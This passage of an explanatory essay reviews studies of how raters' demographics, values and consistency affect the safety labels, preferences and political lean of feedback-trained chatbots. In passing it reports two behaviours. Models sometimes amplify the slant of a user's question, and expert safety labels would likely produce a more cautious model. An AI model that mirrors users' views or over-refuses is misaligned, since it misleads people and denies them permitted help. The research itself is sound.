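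A shift in rank doesn't measure how strongly people's preferences differ. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in preference could move one of them past several others. The average shifts also aren't shares of variance, so they can't be compared with Hu and Collier's percentages. Magistral's fall is more informative than the average because Magistral ranked near the top, where the differences in score were clearer.

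Even that result is hard to interpret, because participants chose their own topics. Younger and older people may have wanted different things from the same answer, or they may have asked about different subjects, and Magistral may have handled the younger group's subjects better. According to an AI classifier, 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information, and health and sport were the most common subjects. HUMAINE therefore suggests that age groups differ even in everyday use, where one might expect nearly everyone to want the same things. Its small figure for politics is much weaker evidence of how conservatives and progressives would judge answers on abortion or immigration.

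It also provides little evidence about safety. Participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% of overall judgments. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similar in this respect or that ordinary conversations rarely test it. Asking two models for a recipe, for example, doesn't show how either would respond to a dangerous request, so the ties can't show whether groups would agree about such responses.

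All three authors work for Prolific, a company that is paid to recruit research participants, and their conclusion that evaluations need demographically balanced samples favours its business. They have released the data, so other researchers can check the analysis. PRISM's participants also came from Prolific, so both datasets describe people who take paid studies online.

In HUMAINE's American data, particular combinations of age and ethnicity accounted for 41.3% of the variation in tie rates between groups, beyond what age and ethnicity contributed separately. But tie rates hardly varied between groups, so the largest of these effects was only 2.0 percentage points.

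### When a small share reverses the majority

The opposite can happen too, as an invented example shows. Two equally large groups choose between answers A and B to a contested question. Each person has a latent preference, a number that is positive if the person prefers A and negative if the person prefers B. The first group's mean is +0.15 and the second's is −0.15. Within each group, preferences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Group membership then explains this share of the variance:

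$$\frac{0.15^2}{0.15^2 + 1^2} = \frac{0.0225}{1.0225} \approx 2.2\%$$

This is within the range that Hu and Collier found, and it makes group membership a poor predictor of an individual's choices. Someone who guessed people's choices from their group would be right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. If few prompts divided the groups this way, a test like the one Orlikowski and colleagues ran could easily miss such a small gain.

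However, 56% of the first group prefer A, compared with 44% of the second, so the two groups' majorities disagree. A pool with 90% of its raters from the first group would prefer A by 54.8% to 45.2%, and a pool with 90% from the second would prefer B by the same margin.

Collecting more data from the first pool would give the developer a more precise estimate of what that pool prefers, but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to the even split in the population. With 100 ratings, each by a different person, B would come out ahead by chance about one time in six. With 10,000, B would almost never come out ahead, because the individual variation that makes up 97.8% of the variance would average out, while the 2.2% that comes from group membership would still determine the winner.

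Training can then amplify the pool's split. At a β of 1, a model that starts undecided would reproduce the split, and few users would notice the difference between models trained on the two pools. At a β of 0.1, if the reward model has learned the pool's preference, the model would give answer A 87% of the time with the first pool and 13% with the second.

Averaging out individual differences takes more people, because further ratings from the same person dilute careless mistakes but only repeat an unusual, settled taste. Suppose all the variation within the example's groups is settled taste, and a developer hires 40 people, about as many as worked on InstructGPT. Even if they are a random sample of the population, their average preference will have a standard error of about 0.16 (the standard deviation of roughly 1 divided by the square root of 40). That is slightly more than the 0.15 by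 which each group's mean differs from zero, so chance differences in which 40 people applied could change the favoured answer as easily as replacing one whole group with the other. With 1,500 people, the standard error falls to 0.026, and the composition of the pool becomes the main concern.

PRISM found both effects by simulating panels of 10 to 100 people, each of which chose its highest-rated model for everybody. It then measured how well each choice suited different parts of the population. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. In the American data, panels of 100 men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by 100 people drawn from a representative sample. Panels of 100 white people chose models that suited the population as a whole but left non-white people worse off.

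The panels chose among finished models, so the simulation doesn't show that training on their ratings would produce equally different models. It does show that group differences in PRISM were large enough to affect a collective decision. It also shows a limit to what a representative pool can achieve, since even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice among the four or so on offer.

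### Divisions that demographic categories miss

The categories researchers use may be part of the reason demographics explain only a small share of raters' disagreement. Age, gender and ethnicity are easy to record, but people who share all three can have very different values. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which raters' moral values or their individual rating habits predicted safety judgments better than demographics did.

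Their own analysis tested one such division, between groups of countries called cultural zones. The zones come from the World Values Survey, which places countries on two scales: from traditional to secular values, and from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. Geography is secondary, so the Philippines is in the same zone as Guatemala. Adding the zones to standard demographics improved predictions of safety ratings in six datasets. A pool that matched the American census on age, gender and ethnicity would contain very little of this variation. The zones are a crude measure because they assign everyone from a country the same values, and on their own they reduced the variance between raters by only 5.08% on average.

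Asking raters more about themselves doesn't always explain more of their disagreement. In Hu and Collier's comparison, the highest share of variation explained was 10.6%, in a toxicity dataset that recorded raters' attitudes and habits, but the share was only 4.5% in another toxicity dataset that recorded attitudes. Standard demographics alone explained 9.7% of the variation in judgments about acceptable behaviour. The datasets differ in too many ways to show how much the extra questions contributed.

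Raters may also disagree because they differ in their experience with AI. PRISM's survey, which Chen and colleagues reanalysed, asked participants how familiar they were with language models. In late 2023, 28% said they were very familiar with them and 10% not at all, and 84% had used one, either directly or inside another product. Frequent users may be quicker to notice padding or an invented fact, and less patient with disclaimers. HUMAINE balanced its sample by age, ethnicity and politics but not by experience, so some of the gap between its age groups may be due to differences in how often they use AI.

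The usual correction for an unrepresentative sample, giving more weight to underrepresented groups, can leave a hidden division of this kind in place. Suppose 40% of the public rarely uses AI, but only 10% of raters in every age group rarely use it. Weighting the age groups to match the census would leave these people at 10% of the pool. The developer could truthfully describe the pool as representative by age, even though people who rarely use AI were still heavily underrepresented.

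## Do groups draw the line on harmful answers differently?

Developers ask raters whether answers are harmful, offensive or unfair, then train models to refuse or soften the kinds of answer that raters object to. Groups differ in these judgments. Most average gaps are small, but on particular content a gap can be wide enough to change the verdict.

### A hundred opinions on one conversation

Most safety datasets contain three to five ratings per item, too few to compare groups. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked a deliberately diverse pool of raters to judge a chatbot's last message in short conversations where people had tried to provoke it into an unsafe reply. In one set, 173 raters in the United States and India supplied 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations. In the other, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers excluded 19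 of them for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Nine of the 25 White raters (36%) called the reply unsafe, compared with 16 of the 23 Black raters (70%). Women and men differed much less, with 61% of women and 55% of men calling it unsafe.

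The verdict on this reply depends on what counts as a fair mix of raters. In a pool with similar numbers of White, Black, Asian and Latino raters, 61 of 104 (59%) called it unsafe. Among the 56 raters who were neither White nor Black, 36 (64%) did. If the pool had instead been 60% White, 13% Black and 27% other, roughly like the US population, the same rates within each group would have put the total at 48%, close to an even split rather than a clear majority. Recruiting a representative pool therefore doesn't guarantee that a minority's objection will prevail, even on a subject that concerns that minority most.

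These percentages come from about two dozen people per group, and Homan and colleagues picked the conversation to illustrate disagreement. Among 350 conversations, chance alone could produce a few gaps this wide. The history of lynching is a good reason to think this gap is real, but we can't use its size to estimate the typical gap.

### Which groups differed on average

To estimate the typical gaps between groups, Homan and colleagues combined both sets, for a total of 101,286 overall judgments by 252 raters. Their mixed model had separate terms for each rater and each conversation, and allowed the effect of ethnicity to vary with gender, age and education.

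Ethnicity alone made no clear difference, except in a catch-all category of seven people, but some combinations of ethnicity and gender did. In the model's estimates, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White men or women. Groups also differed in how they responded to severity. The estimated chance that an Indigenous woman would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones. For White women, it rose by only 11 points.

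Several of these results are uncertain. The pool contained ten Indigenous raters, from peoples as different as Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders. Homan and colleagues estimate that Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are compatible with no difference. Many South Asian raters probably lived in India, and the model had no term for country, so it could not separate ethnicity from place. Age was a strong predictor, but the direction is unclear because older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the results section, while younger raters gave more "unsafe" ratings according to the discussion. Allowing for combinations of characteristics barely improved the model's predictions.

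The definition of "unsafe" may also have widened the gaps. Raters in the 350-conversation set answered 16 questions about each reply, on topics from serious physical harm to brand promotion, and a single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". If a rater had a 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, and the mistakes were independent, they would label about 28% of harmless replies unsafe (1 − 0.98¹⁶). Small differences in care, or in how people read a minor rule, can therefore look like large differences in attitudes to safety.

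Aroyo and colleagues also compared the crowd with the in-house experts who write the guidelines for raters. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the 350 conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse was true on 4%. The researchers deliberately included many unsafe conversations, so the two groups would presumably disagree less about ordinary use. Even so, a developer who trained on the experts' labels would probably get a more cautious model than one who trained on the crowd's, and recruiting a more diverse crowd might not eliminate that difference.

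### Offensive language across 21 countries

Differences between countries could be larger than differences within a single country. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight cultural regions. Each participant rated 40 English-language social media comments on a five-point scale, and each comment had at least three raters from each region.

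Participants from the Arab region gave the highest average score, 1.19 on a scale that apparently runs from 0 to 4. Those from Latin America averaged 1.13. Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and several of its neighbours) had the lowest average, 0.80. Of the 28 possible pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the differences remained after the researchers allowed for age, gender or social status. But the widest gap, 0.39 points, was only about 0.3 standard deviations. Individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. Other rating studies also found that groups account for small shares, which can still shift a pool's majority.

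Countries differed more than regions. The averages for Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina were above 1.2, while China's was below 0.6. Over two thirds of the Chinese participants were between 30 and 50, a larger share than in any other country, so the low score may partly reflect who took part. The regional differences persisted without the Chinese data. All participants had to read and write English well, which is unusual in many of these countries, so the study may understate how much their populations differ.

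Davani and colleagues then tested whether moral values explained the differences, using a questionnaire that scores six moral concerns from 1 to 5. Two of them, Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), partly accounted for the regional pattern. A person who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, about a third of the widest regional gap. For Purity, the increase was 0.05 points.

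A country's average score on Care or Purity had no statistically significant effect, but this is only weak evidence that personal values matter more than national culture. The estimated effect of a country's average Care score was larger than the personal effect (0.27 points), though with only 21 countries it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The personal effect is better established, so two pools with the same nationalities could still differ if one attracted people who worried more about harm.

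### Judging fairness

Raters may have to judge whether a model treats groups equally, as well as whether a single comment is offensive. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 crowdworkers pairs of often toxic comments that differed only in the group mentioned, such as two religions. Participants said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other, and guessed how the average American would answer. The researchers used the 1,500 pairs that had caused the most disagreement in an earlier study.

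The table shows the odds that each group would accept unequal treatment, relative to the comparison group. A ratio below 1 means the group was more inclined to demand equal treatment. An asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance.

| Group (comparison group) | Own opinion | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or over (under 38) | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Independents (Democrats) | 0.81 | 0.68 |
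| Republicans (Democrats) | 1.10* | 1.13 |
| High-school education (bachelor's degree) | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| LGBTQ+ (not LGBTQ+) | 0.94* | 1.25 |
| White (non-White) | 0.94* | 0.91 |
| Men (women) | 1.01* | 0.97* |

Odds ratios can make modest gaps look large. If 40% of people with a bachelor's degree accepted unequal treatment, an odds ratio of 0.79 would mean that about 34% of people with a high-school education did. The subject of the comments mattered more than most characteristics of the raters. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.68 times as high when a pair of comments differed by gender as when it differed by race. Since the pairs were unusually contentious, gaps on ordinary content may be smaller.

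Which groups differed depended on whether participants gave their own view or guessed the average American's. Older people were less willing than younger people to accept unequal treatment themselves, but more likely to think that the average American would accept it. Lerner and colleagues describe the age results the other way round in their text, so the reversal is more certain than its direction. LGBTQ+ participants differed from others only in their guesses about the average American. A developer could therefore reverse a difference between groups, using the same raters, by asking them to apply a typical user's standards instead of their own.

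### Unstable judgments

Some of the disagreement may come from people rating inconsistently rather than from settled views. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had judged the same thing more than once. One PRISM participant scored identical replies to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. Most ratings were more consistent. Across three pairs of prompts that a researcher considered equivalent, 70.8% of raters' scores differed by 15 points or less, and 16.7% differed by more than 30.

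In PluriHarms, less consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Participants did not rate identical prompts twice, so the researchers measured consistency another way. They divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variation in random batches of that person's scores, and counted raters with a high ratio as inconsistent. The less consistent half scored prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the other half.

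The researchers then simulated panels of five raters. A panel labelled a prompt harmful if most of its members scored it above the midpoint. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict than panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half differed from the all-rater panels on 11.

A rater who consistently applies a lenient rule can look inconsistent under this measure. Suppose one rater objects to every prompt about illegal drugs, and another objects only to requests for instructions on making them. The first rater's scores within the theme are all high, while the second's are a mix of high and low, although both apply a stable rule. If a developer removed the second rater, verdicts would become stricter because that rater's view was no longer counted. Some of the 18.6% may therefore reflect a clash of values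 that the filter treated as noise.

Even where judgments are unstable, the instability doesn't easily explain gaps between groups. Ghafouri and colleagues found that ethnicity, age, education, politics and religion explained almost none of the variation in consistency among 97 PluriHarms raters, though such a small sample could miss weak effects. If two groups are equally erratic, their random answers make the gap between them look smaller. If one in six ratings in each group were a coin toss, the 34-point gap over the lynching conversation would correspond to a gap of about 41 points among the other ratings. Instability better explains why individuals disagree and why verdicts by three or five raters are unreliable.

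Groups could also give different ratings because they understand the question differently. Consistency tests would not detect this, since a person who always reads "harmful" as "illegal" would pass them. Davani and colleagues' study partly checked for this by giving half the participants a definition of "extremely offensive" language. Regional differences were somewhat smaller among those participants but remained significant. However, the definition covered only the top of the scale, so people could still have disagreed about what counted as mildly offensive.

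### From labels to refusals

Lerner and colleagues trained classifiers, models that sort text into categories, on labels from different groups to see whether differences in the labels survive training. They had too few personal opinions to train on, so they trained the classifiers to predict participants' guesses about the average American.

Classifiers trained on one group's labels often predicted that group's answers no better than classifiers trained on another group's labels. They should have predicted them better if each group's labels reflected a distinct standard. A classifier trained on White participants' labels predicted non-White participants' answers with 58.4% accuracy, compared with 55.6% for one trained on non-White participants' own labels (guessing would give 50%). A classifier trained on people under 38 also predicted older people's answers better than one trained on older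 people. On a test set drawn from all participants, classifiers trained on different genders, ethnic groups and age groups differed significantly in accuracy, but this may be because the groups differed in how much data they provided and how much their members disagreed.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of the differences that would matter in a chat model. Two classifiers can both be right 60% of the time and still classify many comments differently. Lerner and colleagues adjusted each classifier's cutoff between "unfair" and "not unfair" to suit the group they tested it on. This can hide differences in strictness, because a classifier trained on strict raters' labels gets a new cutoff when tested on lenient raters' labels. A developer who uses a classifier to block a chat model's answers normally sets one cutoff for all users, so the raters' strictness would affect how many answers are blocked.

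Davani and colleagues studied Perspective API, a toxicity classifier already in commercial use. Its scores correlated most strongly with majority judgments from Latin America and the Arab region, and least strongly with those from Oceania and the Sinosphere. The researchers suggest that reliance on crowdworkers in poorer countries might explain this, but they did not test the explanation by retraining the classifier with other raters.

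Like a reward model, such a classifier learns to predict human judgments, so it can show whether that step preserves a group's standard, but not how often a chat model would refuse, because other stages of training affect that too. None of these five studies trained a chat model on different groups' safety judgments and counted its refusals. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would even improve a reward model. Training otherwise identical chat models on different groups' ratings, such as men's and women's judgments of toxicity, is a more direct test.

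## Do feedback-trained models side with particular groups?

Outsiders can rarely retrain a company's model with different raters, but they can ask the finished model about politics and compare its answers with those of different groups. Most feedback-trained models lean left by American standards, and readers from both main parties notice. Because people notice the lean, it would count as a material change if raters had caused it. But companies change many things at once when they turn a pretrained model into an assistant, so we can't tell from the model's politics which change caused the lean.

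### Matching models to survey respondents

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. The 1,498 multiple-choice questions came from 15 surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021, on subjects ranging from guns and abortion to driverless cars. Five of the models were only pretrained, and the other four were trained further on human demonstrations or feedback.

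Santurkar and colleagues measured how likely each model was to continue the question with the letter of each option, without having it write out an answer. They then rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100%, so 60% for the letter A counted as 60% support for option A. They left refusals out of the comparison and measured them separately. Some feedback-trained models refused only 1–2% of the time, although their developers had encouraged them not to take sides on contentious issues.

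Most survey answers have a natural order. If everybody answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, the least work it takes to turn one set of percentages into another. Moving all the answers by one step costs 1, and moving 10% of them by two steps costs 0.2. They converted the distance into a score:

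$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W_q}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

Here *Q* is the set of questions, *W* is the distance for question *q*, and *N* is the number of options. The largest possible distance is *N* − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. A model's representativeness is its score against the whole public or against a particular group.

One of the questions is how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of the public answers "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not too much" and 10% "not at all", while a model always answers "a great deal". To match the public, 30% of the model's answers would have to move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps. The distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1, and the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The table compares this model with three others.

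| Model's answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all" | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% (always the public's favourite) | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% (random choice) | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% (the public's answers in reverse) | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% (always the least popular) | 2.0 | 0.33 |

In this example, choosing at random scores higher than always giving the most popular answer. A low score can therefore mean that a model gives unusual answers, or that it gives common answers too consistently.

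### The shift towards liberals and graduates

All 60 groups matched the public better than any of the nine models. Most models agreed with the public about as closely as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. Human feedback did not improve the match. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning on human feedback, matched the public less closely than davinci, the purely pretrained GPT-3.

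The pretrained models best matched moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with lower incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models best matched Americans who were liberal, well-educated, high-income or not religious. AI21's tuned model still resembled the pretrained ones, so this kind of training doesn't always move a model towards liberals.

OpenAI's models were not liberal on every subject, since both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best on religion. When Santurkar and colleagues told the models to answer as a member of a particular group, most matched that group somewhat better, but they still matched some groups better than others.

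The most striking change was that the answers became less varied. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option. For example, its approval of Joe Biden exceeded 99%, while real Democrats were far less uniform in their views. To test this, the researchers sharpened each group's answers until nearly all the weight fell on the most common one. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 resembled these sharpened versions of liberals and moderates, whose actual answers were much more divided.

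Such certainty can arise even when raters are closely divided, because preference optimisation with a low β amplifies slight majorities. At the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a 55-to-45 split among raters becomes odds of more than 20,000 to 1 in the model's answers, if the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and training reaches its optimum. OpenAI may have used different settings for text-davinci-003.

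The pretrained models' scores are harder to interpret. The listed options received at least 30% of a model's probability on average, and notably more in the tuned models. A pretrained model might therefore have continued many questions with something other than an answer, and its measured opinion came from rescaling the probability it gave to the listed options. Spread-out answers can score well, so some of the apparent fall in representativeness may only reflect that the tuned models respond to the question while the pretrained models hardly do.

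Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reached a similar result in 2022 using statements written by language models. Santurkar and colleagues report that feedback-trained models in that study often took left-leaning, pro-environmental positions. Anthropic's raters were all based in the US, while few of OpenAI's were American. If models trained on feedback from such different pools lean the same way, the raters' nationality is unlikely to be the main reason, although the two pools could still have had similar politics.

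### Do multiple-choice answers count?

People rarely ask a chatbot to pick one letter from a list of options. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues found that models answer differently when they can respond freely. The Political Compass in the title is an online quiz that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

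*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families on this quiz in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, instructions, answer format and other settings. Most models leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but the language, the answer format and the phrasing of the instructions strongly affected their positions. Their positions also shifted systematically when they had to reason in free text or hold a conversation before choosing an option.

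The same paper found that the quiz scores degenerate responses, which express no usable opinion, as near the centre. A pretrained model that can't follow the instructions may therefore look moderate only because its answers are meaningless. If the tuned version answers properly and scores left of centre, training appears to have changed its opinions, when it may only have made them measurable.

Researchers who study political slant accept much of this criticism. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, concedes that political tests have biases and that forced choices don't reflect how people normally use chatbots. Santurkar and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they reordered the options and changed the prompt's format, but they left open whether it would hold in open-ended answers. If the left lean came only from the multiple-choice format, it should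 disappear when models write their own answers.

### What readers see in written answers

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven.

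Readers saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. Their average ratings of the models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. They rated the models from Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers, the second most left-leaning. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that users rated xAI's Grok the most left-wing of the models released by late summer 2025.

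An answer that readers perceive as slanted may still be accurate and fair. Hall acknowledges that readers may find a false statement neutral or a true one biased. The study reduced this problem by focusing on questions of value, such as whether to keep the death penalty. One Alibaba model answered that the United States should abolish it, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Readers who agree can still recognise that the answer is one-sided, which may be why Democrats noticed the slant too.

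Kevin Schaul of the *Washington Post* tested newer models on the same team's questions in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). Each model had to answer in 30 words or fewer, and he recorded whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. It endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy, single-payer health care and abolishing the electoral college. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini presented both sides in the other 93%.

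OpenAI told Schaul that it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. A 30-word limit makes it harder to present two sides, so the percentages probably overstate how one-sided the models' usual answers are. But Gemini presented both sides within the limit almost every time, so the limit alone can't explain the other models' results. Schaul also asked each question five times and found that the balance of arguments stayed fairly stable. The differences between models in the middle of the range are less reliable. For example, if the test used all 30 of the original questions, Claude and Grok differed by a single answer.

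The lean also appears when chatbots are measured against Danish politics instead of American parties. In February and March 2026, researchers in Denmark asked chatbots to take positions on statements from the online tests that match Danish voters with candidates. All the chatbots they tested landed at or left of centre, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). This was another test of stated positions.

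### The developers' own tests

AI companies have published more favourable results from their own tests of their own models. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded in ways that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o.

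OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. That share depends partly on how often people ask about politics. If one answer in 1,000 concerned a contested question, 0.01% of all answers would equal 10% of the answers to contested questions.

Some of the bias OpenAI measured depended on how the user worded the question. The models sometimes amplified the question's slant, which helps whichever side the user is on. Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. A test with only neutral questions will miss this kind of bias.

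Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests for *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The requests in each pair approach the same topic from opposite sides. For example, one asks for an essay defending one party's health policy, and the other asks for an essay defending the other party's. An even-handed model answers both with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. The table shows the scores next to Schaul's results for each company's later model.

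| Company | Even-handedness, as Anthropic reported it in November 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) | not tested |

The companies rank in the same order in both tests, but the gaps between them are very different. Anthropic's test measures whether a model helps both sides equally well, not which side it takes when someone asks whether the death penalty should exist. A model could write equally good essays for both sides and still answer the direct question with arguments from the left, so a model with a clear political lean can score high on even-handedness.

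Anthropic's test also compared the companies' models under different conditions. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Claude's prompt included instructions to behave in the balanced way that earns a high score on the test. Anthropic checked the grades by having GPT-5 score a sample of the answers, and GPT-5 agreed with the original grader on 92% of individual even-handedness judgments. They disagreed most about Llama 4's answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

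### Why the lean doesn't identify the raters

These tests show that many models lean left, but not why. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that they measured how users perceive the models "whatever the underlying reasons or motivations". Comparing a model before and after feedback training doesn't by itself isolate the raters' effect, because several other influences also enter the process in between.

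Santurkar and colleagues' comparison of davinci with text-davinci-003 doesn't follow one model through training. By their own description, text-davinci-003 was an improved version of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had built on another model, code-davinci-002. Some of the shift between the two models could therefore come from different pretraining data, which no rater had judged.

The example answers used in SFT could also have caused the shift. Santurkar and colleagues list text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 as products of SFT on human-written demonstrations, with no preference optimisation, and they too matched liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans best. The lean can therefore arise without raters choosing between pairs of answers. The contractors who wrote the examples may still have influenced it through what they wrote. Replacing the raters while keeping the same example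 answers might have changed little.

Developers' instructions could also cause a leftward shift. A company may tell raters to mark down answers that insult or stereotype minorities, a rule that raters of any political view can follow. The reward model might then learn a broader preference for the language people use when they defend minorities, and training on that preference could move the model's answers about discrimination or immigration to the left, even if no rater had expressed a political opinion. None of the studies described here tests this explanation, but this process would produce the same before-and-after difference as a pool of liberal raters.

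Companies also shape their models' political behaviour directly. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that fit written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as liberal or conservative. Anthropic also reports that the system prompt can make a substantial difference. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, instructing models to take a neutral stance made readers perceive less slant, without any retraining. If one instruction can noticeably reduce a model's lean, developers' decisions may matter as much as the choice of raters, even if the raters originally caused the lean.

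However, models don't always lean the way their developers say they intend. The right-wing social media company Gab says it built its model Arya on Christian values and conservative principles, yet Schaul found that Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model he tested, but still leaned left overall. On transgender rights, it gave only right-leaning arguments, which The Decoder takes as a sign that somebody at xAI had intervened on that topic. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that political quiz results for seven chatbots changed little over time, except for Grok's.

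The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or on their outputs. A model trained on another model's answers, or with another model as its judge, can pick up that model's lean even if its developer hires no raters who share it. The preferences of the earlier model's raters could then persist in the new model, and changing the new company's raters might not remove them.

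### Do the models' opinions resemble the raters'?

If the raters did cause the lean, the models' opinions should resemble theirs. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the InstructGPT raters, who were mostly young and college-educated. None of these raters was 65 or over, which also seems to fit the models' poor match with older Americans. But the researchers caution in a footnote that their method can't determine who the raters were, because OpenAI has not published the datasets behind its commercial models or information about the crowdworkers.

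The purely pretrained models, whose answers no rater had judged, also matched people over 65 poorly. The absence of older raters therefore can't have created this mismatch, though it may have preserved it. Older people write less of the text on the internet, so pretraining data is at least as plausible an explanation.

Education fits better, but US graduates are on average more liberal and less religious than other Americans, so anything that moves a model towards liberal answers will also move it closer to graduates. The model's match with liberals and its match with graduates may therefore result from the same change, rather than being separate evidence of who the raters were.

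The match is poor on income and religion. OpenAI's tuned models were closest to Americans with high incomes, but many of the InstructGPT raters were freelancers from the Philippines and Bangladesh, who probably earned far less. The models also matched secular Americans better than Muslims or people who often attend religious services, although the Philippines and Bangladesh are both highly religious. The raters may have been unusually secular, or they may have applied OpenAI's guidelines instead of their own beliefs. The survey also classified opinions only by American groups, so it had no category for a young graduate in Manila, whose views might combine one American party's economic positions with the other's religious positions.

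Even a perfect match between a model's answers and a group's opinions wouldn't prove that raters from that group had trained the model. Depending on the company's rules, conservative raters could produce answers that liberals like, and liberal raters could produce neutral answers. OpenAI's published survey covered its raters' age, gender, ethnicity, nationality and education, but not their politics, the characteristic most relevant to explaining a political lean.

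## What changes when only the raters change?

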